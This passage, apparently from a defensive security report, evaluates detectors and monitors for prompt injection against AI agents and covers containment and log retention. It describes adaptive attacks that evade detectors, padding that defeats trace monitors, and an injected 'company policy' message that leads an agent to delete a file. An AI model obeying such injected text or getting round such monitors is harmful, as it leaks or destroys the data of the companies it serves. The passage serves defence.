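| Zavrak | ATBench sessions, which are shorter and use many more tools | The same method | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Web pages in HTML | GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Web pages in HTML | Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% |
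| Chen and colleagues | Web pages in HTML | BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% |

Every false-alarm rate in the table is above 1%. The web-page rates are per page, and an agent may read many pages in one run. If BrowseSafe-Guard's errors were independent, about 13% of ordinary ten-page runs would contain at least one false alarm. Its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages, so it may do worse on pages from other sources.

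In their own search for injections, the researchers started with about 1.09 million different pages that a working browser agent had read and that a classifier or keyword search had flagged. Three language models voted on each page and confirmed an injection in only 5.3%. The search was deliberately broad, but a team that alerted on every such match would have had to review about 18 false alerts for each real one.

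A separate detector can still be worthwhile. When Chen and colleagues had models carry out tasks on the attacked pages, the models sometimes followed the injections. In 74% of those cases, the same model had recognised the page as an attack when asked only to classify it.

### When attackers adapt

Most of these tests use fixed attacks, but real attackers can reword a message until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against programs and people that adapted their attacks to each defence. Four of the defences were detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

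After each attempt, the attacking program received the detector's verdict and confidence score. An outsider emailing a company's agent wouldn't normally get these. But some detectors are free to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy first.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that rewriting attacks raised the share missed by one detector, Prompt-Guard-2, from 59% to 99%, and by another, ProtectAI-v2, from 65% to 87%. But the rewritten attacks worked on the target model only 15% to 20% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the originals. Even a detector that misses nearly everything may therefore reduce the number of successful hijacks, because rewriting attacks to avoid it makes them less effective.

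Trace detectors have similar weaknesses. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to each injected message, their statistical model's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't test whether the padded messages would still fool an agent.

One message that got past Protect AI's detector said company policy required staff to log calendar changes by deleting a certain file. This looks like an ordinary office instruction, and a text detector strict enough to block it would also block many real ones. The attack is easier to detect with a rule based on the agent's actions, because a request to move a meeting shouldn't lead to a deleted file. Alerts are better based on what the agent does, with text detectors used to stop crude attacks and add context to the alerts.

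### Which containment can run automatically

The attacker in the Cloudflare incident exported the company's support cases in less than four minutes, and the image request in EchoLeak would have taken about a second. An analyst with five minutes to respond would be too late to stop either. Trace detectors like those that Abbasi and colleagues and Zavrak tested would also be too late, because they examine a session after it has finished. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, StepShield, that scores monitors on how early they detect harm.

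Where data can leave in seconds, the control has to act before it leaves. For example, it can hold the proposals agent's email to a new domain until someone approves it. A mistaken hold delays one email, and the agent can continue other work.

Automatically pausing the whole agent is much more disruptive. Suppose an agent completes 200 runs an hour, and each alert pauses it for 30 minutes. With the broad rule's 1% false-alarm rate, the agent would work for about half an hour between false alerts, so it would be paused half the time. With the sequence rule, it would work for about 50 hours between false alerts and be paused roughly 1% of the time.

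A team can also compare the harm of a wrong stop with the harm of missing a real case. The sequence rule gives about seven false alerts for each true one, so an automatic action makes sense if it prevents more than seven times as much harm in a real case as a wrong stop causes. For the broad rule, it would have to prevent about 560 times as much. If a wrongly held email costs the company $5 in lost time, holding emails under the sequence rule is worthwhile if a real leak would cost more than about $36. Most leaks of customer data would easily exceed that. An automatic pause might not be worthwhile if it stops a sales department for half an hour.

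Software can reasonably block an unfamiliar domain, hold a message, or remove the sending tool for one session without waiting for a person, because a mistake would do little harm. It should normally wait for the owner before pausing a shared agent or revoking a token that other programs need. However, it can revoke a token immediately if the token is used from an address outside the vendor's published list, as in the Drift thefts, because the evidence is strong and the thief may need only minutes. It should never clear memory automatically, because doing so destroys evidence.

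Automation also gives outsiders a new way to disrupt an agent. If a company pauses its agent whenever attack text appears in an email, anyone can pause it by sending such an email. The trigger should therefore be an action the agent attempts. The system should also limit how many messages it holds before calling a person, because a faulty update could make a rule flag every message. After reaching that limit, it should still hold messages that contain private data. Otherwise an attacker could trigger enough alerts to reach the limit and get one of those messages through.

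### What full logs cost

Many of these rules need the text of prompts and tool results, which is also the most sensitive part of the log. Zavrak tested neural networks on RAS-Eval with and without that text. The best network's AUROC fell from 0.917 with the text to 0.640, not much better than guessing, when it had only tool names, response lengths and a coarse fingerprint of the inputs.

The loss may be smaller for other attacks. In RAS-Eval, attackers mostly changed the inputs and outputs of tools, while the agent kept using the same tools. A hijack that makes an agent send an unexpected email also changes the list of actions. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC of 0.936 without reading any text. But it relied partly on the length of tool results, and its catch rate fell to zero when the researchers padded the injections. A company that can't store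 text should still be able to detect some data theft but will have trouble finding manipulated inputs or proving that an injection caused anything.

Storage adds to the cost. Because each model call repeats the whole conversation, a log that stores every full prompt contains the same text many times. Suppose a run has ten model calls, and each adds 20 kilobytes of new text. For a million runs, storing only the new text takes 200 gigabytes, while storing every full prompt takes 1.1 terabytes. Many SIEM products charge by volume, so it is usually cheaper to send the SIEM only the fields that its rules test and keep the text elsewhere, with an identifier to connect the two.

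Full logs also collect secrets. If an agent opens a file that contains a password, the password ends up in its trace. An agent that read support cases like Cloudflare's would copy the API tokens in them into its log.

Software can remove recognisable credentials before it stores a trace, but deleting them makes it harder to work out what leaked. It is better to replace each credential with a keyed hash, which nobody can recreate without a separate secret key. Responders who hold that key can then check whether a particular credential was in the stolen text, and the log doesn't reveal it to anyone else. Automatic removal misses unusual credentials, so the company still has to restrict who can read the text.

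Most companies can reasonably keep the full text for perhaps 30 days and the record of accounts, tools, recipients and times for at least 180. Two people should have to approve access to the text, and the log should record each time someone reads it. When an alert fires, the system should automatically preserve the full text of that session and of any earlier session that wrote to the agent's memory. If nobody notices an attack for two months, most of its text would still be lost, so a company whose agents handle especially valuable data may want to keep the text longer despite the added privacy risk.
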